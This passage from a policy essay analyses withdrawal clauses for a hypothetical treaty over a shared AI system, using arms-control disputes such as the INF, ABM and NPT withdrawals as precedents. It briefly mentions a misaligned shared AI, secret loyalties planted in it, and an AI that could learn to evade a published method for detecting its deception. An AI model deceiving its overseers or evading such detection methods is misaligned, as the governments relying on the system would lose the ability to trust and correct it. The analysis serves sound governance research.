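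The word "decides" lets the party that wants to leave judge both whether the events are extraordinary and whether they endanger it. Lawyers call this a self-judging clause. Under the ABM Treaty, the party leaving had to give the other side a statement of the events, and under the NPT it must give one to all the other parties and the United Nations Security Council. But it can leave even if no one finds the statement convincing. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012), most exit clauses in other fields require no reasons.

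The party must then wait three months under the NPT or six under the ABM Treaty. Helfer points out that the party's obligations continue in full during this notice period and that it remains responsible for any breach it commits in that time.

The only limit on the content of the reasons is that the events must relate to the treaty's subject. This limit would exclude very little under a settlement, because almost anything that made a government want its own AI back would relate to AI.

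A party that leaves under this clause has no legal need to accuse anyone, but an accusation can still help it politically. A leader who says the shared system is dangerous will find it easier to justify leaving a popular agreement, and allies will find it harder to object. A settlement would add another motive, because if the other parties believe the claim, they may stop using the joint successor and fall further behind the party that left.

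### The United States and the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty. In its diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the US government said that weapons of mass destruction had spread since 1972 to states and other groups, some of them prepared to use such weapons against the United States, and that several countries were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that it had to build missile defences, which the treaty prevented. It didn't accuse Russia of breaking the treaty, and it called relations between the two countries cooperative.

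*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001) called the decision a mistake but acknowledged that the ABM Treaty gave each side the right to leave. Putin added that the decision did not threaten Russia's security. The White House welcomed his remarks the same day in *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

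A sceptic could say that missiles had been spreading gradually for decades and that the United States left mainly because it wanted to build what the treaty prohibited, but nobody had to settle whether that was true. If the treaty had allowed withdrawal only in response to a Russian violation, the US government would have had to allege one or stay. It did cite Russian violations when it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

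The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the best example of a free exit that stayed peaceful, but the conditions were favourable. Putin explained his calm by saying that Russia had long had weapons that could get through missile defences. A party to a settlement on a shared AI would have no such reassurance, because it would have shut down the system it needed to match the one the departing party was about to restart.

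When the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty on cutting long-range nuclear weapons, it listed events that would entitle Russia to leave. One was an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, according to the law quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000). A similar list in a settlement would make it harder to pass off an ordinary grievance as an extraordinary event, but a dishonest government would also know exactly what to allege.

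### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave. Hansard's *North Korea*, the record of a British minister's answer in parliament, gives the country's two grounds for leaving. One was Team Spirit, a military exercise by the United States and South Korea. The other was a request by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for special inspections of North Korean nuclear facilities.

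In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1993), Russia, Britain and the United States questioned whether these reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. The Irish government told Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (1993), that it did not accept them as sufficient. Bunn and Timerbaev later asked how one of many such exercises, or an alleged lack of impartiality among inspectors, could have jeopardized the withdrawing country's supreme interests. But the treaty gives no one the power to reject a notice of withdrawal.

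North Korea cited an attempt to check its compliance as a reason to stop complying. A party to a settlement that was secretly rebuilding its AI could likewise treat the arrival of inspectors as the event that entitled it to leave.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, a day before it was due to take effect. The IAEA's *Memorandum of DPRK Foreign Ministry* (1994) shows that North Korea used the suspension to claim a "unique status" and to object that the demand for full inspections disregarded that status. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all. The normal three-month notice period would have run until 10 April, but North Korea said its exit took effect on 11 January because it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. The United States and others sought a statement from the Security Council, but China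 and Russia blocked it.

North Korea described its withdrawal as self-defence against American threats and said it did not intend to produce nuclear weapons (PBS, 2003). It tested one in 2006 and another in 2009. The Security Council responded with sanctions, but the country's status under the treaty remained unresolved for the other members, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010).

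The other states never accepted North Korea's reasons for leaving, but it built the bomb anyway. The clause also left a gap about pausing a notice of withdrawal. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which supplies default rules for treaties, lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule about pausing one. If a pause stops the notice period from running, a party can serve all but the last day and then remain able to leave on one day's warning for years. A settlement could easily prevent this, and should say that a suspended notice lapses and the party must restart the full notice period.

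### Leaving because another party broke the treaty

The Vienna Convention also covers exits based on an accusation. Article 60 lets a party respond to another's material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the innocent one may invoke the breach to end or suspend it. If there are more, the others can end it by unanimous agreement. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach particularly affects it, or if the treaty is of a kind where one violation radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example of that kind.

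Article 65 requires the party to notify the others of its claim, its reasons and what it proposes to do, and normally to give them at least three months to object. If any of them objects, the parties must look for a peaceful solution. All this is much more demanding than letting a party decide for itself that its supreme interests are in danger. The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

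These rules fit a misaligned joint successor badly, because only a party can breach a treaty and the successor isn't one. Suppose every government supplied the engineers and data it had promised and the joint team followed the agreed procedure, but the training still produced aims that nobody chose. The system would be misaligned even though no party had done anything wrong. The same is true of a secret loyalty, unless a government planted it on purpose.

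Other parts of the Convention also offer little basis for leaving over misalignment. Article 61 covers the permanent disappearance or destruction of something the treaty depends on, and a misaligned AI is still running. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee it, a condition Finke (2026) quotes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Governments that had discussed misalignment throughout the negotiations could hardly claim they had not foreseen it.

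A settlement without an exit clause would therefore be difficult to leave lawfully. Under Article 56, a party to such a treaty may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must then give twelve months' notice. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who helped draft these rules, put disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. A party determined to leave would have a strong reason to accuse another government of planting a secret loyalty in the shared AI, since that would present a technical fault as a breach.

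### How closely a court would look

A tribunal can sometimes review a government's reasons even under a self-judging clause. The leading case comes from trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if it acts during a war or another emergency in international relations. In 2016 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), Russia relied on this exception and argued that the WTO had no power to examine its decision.

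The panel that heard the case disagreed. The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) holds that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact, which a panel can decide. The panel found that one had existed since 2014, given the armed conflict in Ukraine. A government may generally define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith. The panel's example of bad faith was a government relabeling ordinary trade interests as essential security interests to escape its obligations.

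The panel applied the good-faith rule in two steps. First, the government must describe the interests at stake in enough detail to show that they are real, and it must give more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Second, its measures must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting those interests. If they do, the government alone decides whether they are necessary.

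Russia passed this test even though it never explicitly stated which interests it was protecting. The panel found its hints "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so obvious. Ukraine argued that Russia's real motive was retaliation for Ukraine's decision to pursue economic integration with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to the resulting trade agreement, but called this only part of the explanation, because Ukraine's choice of trading partner was connected to the conflict. Russia's security defence succeeded even though Russia also had an economic motive.

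*The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a trade lawyer's blog post from the day the panel report came out, called the plausibility standard "pretty loose". The lawyer still thought the United States would have trouble meeting that standard for the tariffs it had imposed on national security grounds, and probably wouldn't obey a ruling against it.

A tribunal could apply the same test to an alarm about a joint successor. The test would catch a government that gave no details, or one that reported a fault in the system's medical advice and responded by restarting a missile-guidance AI. It would probably not catch the government that searched the archive for a defect and found a real one, since it could describe the defect precisely and plausibly say it needed its own system.

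Even this light review would require different wording from the usual arms-control clause. In the trade agreement, the words "which it considers" do not cover the existence of the emergency, so the panel could check whether one existed. In the supreme-interests clause, the word "decides" covers the events too. WTO members have also agreed in advance to let panels hear their disputes, while neither the ABM Treaty nor the NPT has a court that can rule on a withdrawal.

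### Notice periods

If nobody can reject a party's reasons for leaving, the notice period is the others' main protection. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 international agreements. Helfer reports that 60% of them had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always did, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods across treaties generally are twelve months and six months.

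States rarely leave treaties. Helfer's earlier study, *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5%, had ever had a member withdraw. This is mildly reassuring about letting parties leave freely, although few of those treaties kept a government from a chance at military dominance.

Under a settlement, a notice period could reduce the advantage a party gains by leaving. Take again the party that needs six months to restart its AI while its rival needs two years, and so would have no competitor for eighteen months. If it must wait until its notice expires, but the rival may begin rebuilding as soon as notice is given, four months' notice cuts its lead to fourteen months, twelve months' notice cuts it to six, and eighteen months' notice eliminates it. This works only if the party really waits,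 which inspectors would have to confirm. Long notice is also hard on an honest government, which would have to live with a system it believes to be dangerous for the whole period.

### Two proposals for AI agreements

Two recent proposals use the supreme-interests clause in treaties that would limit AI development, so neither involves a joint successor. They are nearly opposite in how hard they would make it to leave.

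Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. The agreement would run for five years while a new organization worked out when it would be safe to relax the cap. Any party could leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke chose this period for the case where a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would still have time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data.

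Finke also grades several possible conditions for relaxing or leaving the agreement. Extraordinary-events clauses get a high grade for preserving sovereignty, a medium one for precedent, and low ones for verifiability and accuracy. Accuracy means how well a condition reflects whether the risks have been dealt with. The low grade for accuracy seems right, because a party may decide to leave for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

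Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country could build frontier AI, citing the disputes over the ABM Treaty and the NPT and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval treaty is weak support because, by Finke's own account, it let a party leave without giving any reason after about fourteen years, several parties violated it, and Japan eventually gave notice. A settlement also needs an exit because the shared system itself may be the source of danger, a reason that doesn't apply to Finke's agreement.

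The other proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It keeps the self-judging wording but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing country must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the supervision of the agreement's technical body and leading members. After it leaves, the others may still sabotage or attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

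Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They think barriers are necessary because one departure could set off others, and they cite North Korea as a case where sanctions after the fact were not enough. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

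Under this draft, a country can leave for any reason, but it can't take its AI capacity with it. That would remove most of the motive for a false claim of misalignment. In the model used earlier, leaving was worth 115 because the party could restart its own AI. If it must give up its hardware, leaving might be worth only 40, compared with 100 for staying with a sound successor. A party that was lying about misalignment wouldn't leave on those terms, even if raising an alarm carried no penalty. But an honest government wouldn't leave either unless it thought misalignment was more than 20% likely, and if it did leave, it would be without advanced AI while its neighbours went on running a system it feared.

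### Free exits and closed exits

A settlement could let any party leave for any reason, or only if the shared AI is found to be misaligned. Under the second rule, every government that wants to leave would have to allege misalignment, whether it dislikes the terms, has made a breakthrough or is frightened of the AI.

Alarms raised as a pretext for leaving would make true alarms harder to believe. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the joint successor is misaligned, and that if it is, some party raises an alarm 60% of the time. Suppose also that if the system is sound, honest mistakes cause an alarm 3% of the time and pretexts 20% of the time. An alarm then means only a 12% chance that the system is misaligned. If letting parties leave freely cut pretextual alarms to 2%, that chance would rise to 39%. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. An alarm is stronger evidence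 of misalignment when governments have fewer other reasons to raise one.

Governments may also refuse to sign an agreement that they can't leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes exit clauses as insurance that encourages states to join, and long notice periods as a way to prevent sudden opportunistic exits. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger will often insist on an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. The other parties to a settlement have the most reason to fear that state's departure.

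Treaties without an exit clause do sometimes keep a party from leaving. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General held that North Korea needed the consent of all the other parties. According to Helfer, North Korea appears to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report under the covenant. But it gave up little by staying, since the covenant did not bar it from getting a weapon it wanted.

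A completely free exit removes the need for a party to lie about its reasons, but it lets a party with a breakthrough leave when leaving is most dangerous to everyone else. The others would expect this and keep their own reserve systems. A slow exit that requires no reason and gives the departing party no head start seems better than either extreme.

Even then, the fallback clause could encourage false alarms. If a party can leave without a reason after twelve months, but can restart its AI immediately by alleging misalignment, a false allegation gives it a year's head start, and some governments will make one. If both routes let a party restart its AI at the same time and on the same terms, a false alarm won't help it leave, though it might still lie to make the others stop using a sound system. But a government with a true alarm may be unable to wait a year, so the alarm would need to bring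 some quicker protection that is of little use to a party planning to race.

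## Arms-control accusations and what became of them

Nobody has raised an alarm about a shared AI, but governments have for decades accused one another of breaking arms-control agreements. Five of those disputes concern a cruise missile, a radar station, a tunnel, cancelled inspections and a suspected nuclear test. In each, a government made a serious technical accusation, and in several it also had other reasons to dislike the agreement.

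The comparison is limited because a claim that a shared AI is misaligned is mainly an accusation against the AI. In these arms-control disputes, the accused was always a government, which could confess, let inspectors in or destroy the offending object.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors visit its missile sites until 2001. After that, each relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence to find out whether the other was cheating.

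According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a report written for the US Congress, Russia began testing the missile in 2008, but the United States did not make its accusation public until July 2014. The US government had told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed its NATO allies in January 2014. Two senators asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to avoid spoiling the Senate's debate on New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

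Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms-control official, gave a more innocent explanation. The INF Treaty allowed long-range cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, and a country could test such missiles on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. A long flight from a Russian test site therefore did not prove a violation. Gottemoeller said the US government learned only later in the test series that this missile was meant to be deployed on land.

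The first public account of how the violation worked came in late 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. It said that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could have been legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could travel a banned distance from a mobile launcher. The charge depended on showing that both sets of tests used the same missile, which is much harder than photographing a single illegal launch.

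Until then the United States had released its evidence in small pieces. In 2014 it neither named the missile nor offered any proof. In 2015 Gottemoeller said that Russia had flight-tested the missile as a ground-launched system to banned ranges, as quoted in *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, an analysis from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. That account was much simpler than the one Coats later gave. Outside experts spent years guessing which missile the government meant, and several guessed wrong.

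In April 2017 the State Department disclosed that it had privately given Russia the Russian designation of the launch vehicle, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that in November a White House official, Christopher Ford, identified the missile as the 9M729. By then Russia had begun to deploy it.

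Russia denied the charge throughout, but its denials changed. At first its officials said they had looked into the matter and considered it closed. In 2017 the foreign ministry dismissed the American information as "odd bits and pieces of signals", according to the Arms Control Association's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017). After the United States published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said its range was legal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in November 2018 that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range.

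Russia also accused the United States of three violations. Two of the charges, about the rockets that the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests and about American armed drones, were fairly weak. The treaty allowed older rocket stages as targets, and a drone flies home after an attack, which makes it more like an aircraft than a missile.

The third charge was more serious. The United States had installed Mk-41 launchers at a missile-defence base in Romania, and American warships fire long-range Tomahawk cruise missiles from launchers of the same family. The US government replied that the Romanian version lacked the software and equipment for firing Tomahawks. Russia had no way to check this, and the Congressional Research Service noted that convincing Russia of the difference might be difficult.

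In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the United States demonstrated that its launchers in Romania couldn't fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military officers in Moscow. It said the 9M729 was about half a metre longer than an older, legal missile because it had a bigger warhead and a different guidance system. The United States and its NATO allies sent no officials because they considered the event a publicity exercise.

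Andrea Thompson, the American negotiator, said that an inspection couldn't confirm how far the missile would fly. That is true of inspecting a canister on display, but *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty* (Arbatov, 2018) had suggested a more useful check, in which American inspectors would arrive at short notice and measure the launch tubes or fuel sections of missiles in service. Arbatov thought experts could have settled both sides' complaints fairly quickly and that the main obstacles were political.

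No one had the authority to judge the dispute. The treaty had created a Special Verification Commission, but only as a place for the parties to talk. The United States called a session in November 2016, the first in well over a decade. Neither that session nor a second in December 2017 resolved the dispute.

NATO assessed the American accusation, although its other members were all allies of the United States. In October 2018 its Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". Two months later, NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia was in violation. Coats had given the public account of the tests days earlier, while American officials were seeking more European support, as Eckel (2018) noted in *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*. The allies may have found the fuller evidence convincing. But President Trump had also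 announced in October that the United States was leaving the treaty, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* suggests that NATO supported the American position to avoid an open conflict with Washington.

On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it suspended its obligations at once. Russia suspended its own the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

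The best public evidence appeared six years later. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since late August. One of these missiles reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October and killed four people in the Lviv region, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). Analysts reviewed pictures of debris marked 9M729. Russia's defence ministry did not reply to Reuters' questions.

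Ukraine is at war with Russia and had good reason to publicise the launches, which broke no treaty because the INF Treaty no longer existed. They can't prove what the missile could do in 2014, because Russia might have extended its range later. But a flight of more than twice the treaty's limit fits the American account far better than the Russian one, and the United States was very probably right.

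### Other American reasons for leaving

Even if the accusation was true, the United States may have left partly for other reasons. When Trump announced the withdrawal, he cited China as well as Russia. China had never joined the treaty and had been building missiles of the kind it banned. In 2011, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, John Bolton argued in a newspaper article that it should either cover more countries or end. Bolton was later the national security adviser who took the news of the withdrawal to Moscow.

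The United States also wanted missiles of its own. In its defence act for 2018, Congress told the Pentagon to start a programme for a land-based cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. The Trump administration began research that the treaty allowed, and said it would stop if Russia complied. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile from an Mk-41 launcher. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the missile would have violated the treaty. The Pentagon said the launcher was not the system installed in Romania, but the test is unlikely to have reassured Russia.

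Leaving was also an odd remedy for the violation. The stated aim was to bring Russia back into compliance, but the end of the treaty freed Russia to deploy as many of the missiles as it liked. Defense Secretary James Mattis had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. The American government's refusal to look at the missile in January 2019 suggests that it had already made up its mind, though looking would have settled little.

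However, the Obama administration made the same accusation for years while trying to save the treaty. The Trump administration at first did the same, and one of its senior diplomats called the treaty a pillar of international security. Also, a government can't be expected to observe a two-party treaty alone forever.

The Obama administration accused Russia without wanting to leave the treaty, so the accusation itself was not a pretext. The Trump administration's motives for leaving are harder to judge. If China had owned no such missiles, the administration might have kept pressing Russia for a few more years, or it might have left anyway. The United States seems to have withdrawn over a well-founded claim but with mixed motives.

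One administration might raise a sincere alarm about the joint successor, intending only to have it repaired. If the inquiry outlasts that administration, a later one that dislikes the settlement will inherit an unresolved accusation backed by years of honest work. Looking into the motives of the officials who first raised the alarm would reveal nothing suspicious.

Like other arms-control treaties, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let a party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, so the United States could have left by citing China alone. It still accused Russia of violating the treaty, and the accusation was politically useful. In February 2019, NATO declared that Russia would bear sole responsibility for the treaty's end, which its members could hardly have said if the United States had only wanted to put missiles in Asia.

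Russia could have used the same clause. Its defence minister had told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty because of missiles in Iran, Pakistan and China. Coats believed that Russia stayed to keep the United States constrained while quietly building its own missiles. A party that wants its own AI back could likewise leave openly or cheat in secret. A settlement that heavily penalises every exit may reduce false claims of misalignment but lead more parties to hide data centres.

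### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars to warn of missile attacks only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could also help run a nationwide missile defence. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which would have been legal, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

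The Reagan administration had a reason to discredit the ABM Treaty, which would have obstructed the large programme to develop missile defences that it had announced in March 1983. But its charge about the radar station was true. The Soviet government let American congressmen tour the unfinished station in 1987, and in October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that it violated the treaty. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the station. The United States did not leave the treaty over the radar.

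The American evidence was about as good as such evidence gets. Nobody can hide a building of that size, and the United States could describe where it stood and which way it faced without revealing much about American satellites. The dispute still lasted six years, and it ended because a new leadership in Moscow wanted better relations.

Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station, so some of the officials who issued the earlier denials may have believed them. A country's diplomats could likewise sincerely deny that a joint AI had a secret loyalty if their security service had planted it without telling them.

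### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its production of plutonium in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In August 1998 news broke that American intelligence suspected the country of building a secret reactor or plutonium plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The suspicion rested largely on satellite pictures of an enormous excavation. North Korea denied the accusation and demanded $300 million to allow an inspection.

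In March 1999 North Korea settled for less than it had demanded and agreed to let Americans visit the site, and the United States provided additional food aid. An American team went in that May and found a large, unfinished and empty network of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant and was poorly suited to housing either. The Americans returned a year later and found nothing new.

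The North Korean dispute is the only one of the five in which an inspection showed the suspicion to be mistaken, at least about what was there when the inspectors arrived. North Korea had nine months to empty the tunnels before the inspection, but a reactor would have been hard to remove without leaving traces. The inspectors could not establish what the tunnels were for.

This accusation was probably an honest mistake too. The Clinton administration had negotiated the 1994 agreement and was defending it against critics in Congress, so it had little to gain from finding a violation. The agreement survived the false alarm and lasted until late 2002.

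Kumchang-ri also shows that someone has to pay for an inspection. North Korea was innocent of this particular charge but still gained from it. If an accused party can demand payment for each inspection, it has a reason to look suspicious. A settlement should therefore set the terms of access before anyone makes an accusation.

### Suspended inspections under New START

New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. They had carried out 328 by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Inspections stopped in March 2020 by mutual agreement because of the pandemic. When the United States announced on 8 August 2022 that it intended to resume them, Russia exempted all of its sites from inspection the next day. It said that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United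 States. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission four days before it was due to start.

In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was breaking the treaty on both counts. It said Russian inspectors were free to come to the United States, and that the treaty allowed exemptions only for particular sites with particular problems. Russia rejected the finding and accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's weapons limits. On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation.

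The Russian foreign ministry gave two legal grounds for the suspension: a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change of circumstances. It said circumstances had changed because the United States supported Ukraine and wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. The United States called the suspension invalid. It stopped sharing its own data in March and its daily notifications in June, and said it would reverse these countermeasures if Russia complied.

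Both sides knew that no American inspector had visited a Russian base since the pandemic began. They disagreed only about whose fault it was, so better satellites would not have settled the dispute. Russia more or less stated its motive, since its foreign ministry based much of its case on the war in Ukraine.

In this dispute it was the accused party, Russia, that suspended its obligations, and it suspended only some of them. It promised to respect the limits on numbers of weapons but ended the inspections that would have shown whether it did. The treaty expired in February 2026. A party to a settlement could try something similar by citing an alleged earlier breach as grounds for closing its data centres to inspectors, while saying that it still had no AI of its own. The fallback clause should specify what happens in that case, because such a suspension gives a party most of what it needs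 for a secret restart.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Both countries say they observe a voluntary moratorium.

In 2020 the State Department said that Russia had carried out nuclear experiments with some explosive yield, and that the department could not rule out that China had broken its testing moratorium. It put the details in a classified annex. The Federation of American Scientists complained that officials hostile to arms control were already using these unproven claims as evidence of cheating.

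The charge against China became more specific on 6 February 2026, when Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno alleged China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves. Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time and a magnitude of 2.75. "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," Yeaw said, as quoted in NDTV's *How A 2020 Tremor Through Central Asia Unmasked China's Nuclear Secrets*.

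Independent monitors were much less sure. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna, said its stations had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. It could not tell what had caused them, because they were far smaller than the nuclear explosions it can identify, which are equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It found features consistent with an explosion, but small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them.

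The seismic signal doesn't settle the matter either, because a hidden test of a few hundred tonnes would produce about the same signal as a minor earthquake. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a National Academies report that decoupling in hard rock might make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) gives NORSAR's estimate for the two events as 3 to 15 tonnes, so if they were decoupled explosions, the real yield could be anywhere from 60 to 600 tonnes. Radioactive traces would be better evidence, but as of March Osugi knew of no announcement that anyone had found them.

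China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The timing makes this somewhat plausible. On 30 October 2025, three months before the accusation, Trump had ordered testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that order immediately before describing the alleged Chinese test. But American officials had voiced suspicions about China's test site since 2019. Osugi found the connection between the accusation and the testing plans unclear, which seems right.

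The treaty has a procedure for this sort of dispute. A country can ask another for an explanation and, if that fails, request an on-site inspection, in which inspectors could look for evidence near the source of the tremor. But countries can't use this procedure until the treaty enters into force. A settlement could have the same problem if the parties adopted the joint successor first and left the inspection rules for a later protocol.

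The accusations still lacked independent confirmation in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). On 30 September the United States had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The American and Chinese governments were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, and the American side was pushing for them, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). An accuser that wanted only an excuse would have little use for better detectors or reciprocal visits, so both are modest evidence that the American concern is sincere, though weaker evidence of whether it is correct.

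### Why accusers keep their evidence secret

In most of these disputes, the accuser said it knew more than it could reveal. The usual reason is that evidence of cheating also shows how the accuser obtained it. If the United States publishes exactly how far a secret Russian missile flew, Russian engineers can work out which satellite, radar or intercepted signal could have provided the figure. They can then encrypt the signal or move the next test. If an informant provided the information, they may be imprisoned or killed.

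Each side in the INF dispute suspected the other of trying to gather intelligence. Coats said that Russia kept demanding details to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Russia accused the United States of inventing the charge to learn more about Russian missiles, according to The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018). Both suspicions could have been partly justified, because someone sincerely seeking proof would ask the same questions as a spy.

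Secrecy was probably not the only reason the Obama administration released no conclusive evidence. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that another reason may have been that the violation was less straightforward than people assumed. The administration had no single picture of an illegal launch to publish, because its case depended on linking two kinds of tests.

The United States lost some credibility by withholding its evidence. Four years after the public accusation, SIPRI still used the word "if" when it wrote about the violation, and NATO's Secretary General still called it only plausible. Later disclosure did have an effect, as Russia admitted that the missile existed only after the United States had published its name.

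When a government publishes no proof of an accusation, observers should doubt the accusation more if that government usually publishes its strong evidence. Suppose observers believe that 60% of a government's accusations rest on strong evidence, and that it has nothing convincing to publish for the rest. If it publishes its strong evidence only 30% of the time, an accusation made without published proof still has a 51% chance of being well supported. If it publishes its strong evidence 90% of the time, the chance is only 13%. A secretive government therefore loses little credibility by publishing nothing, which benefits it when it has no convincing evidence.

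Publishing only part of the evidence also carries a risk, because outsiders may judge the whole case by its weakest part. The seismic data on the alleged Chinese test came partly from an international network, so outside experts could check the American claim, and they found the data too weak to support it. American officials may have better evidence that they can't share.

Coats took a reasonable middle course by describing in some detail what Russia had done, but not how the United States knew. This made the charge clear enough to argue about, but outsiders still had to take the facts on trust. Russia contradicted them in January 2019, saying that all its ground-to-ground tests at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the limit.

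A government that raises an alarm about a joint successor AI should have less excuse for secrecy than one that makes an arms-control accusation. All the parties own the system, so in principle all of them can examine it, and a claimant that has found something wrong can usually show the others where to look. It might still have good reason to withhold two kinds of evidence. One is intelligence from inside another government, such as an intercepted message about planting a secret loyalty. The other is a private method for catching the AI in deception, because publishing the method might teach the AI to evade it, a risk that doesn't arise with missiles.

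### Comparing the cases

The table treats Russia's complaint about the American launchers as a separate case, because nobody ever settled it.

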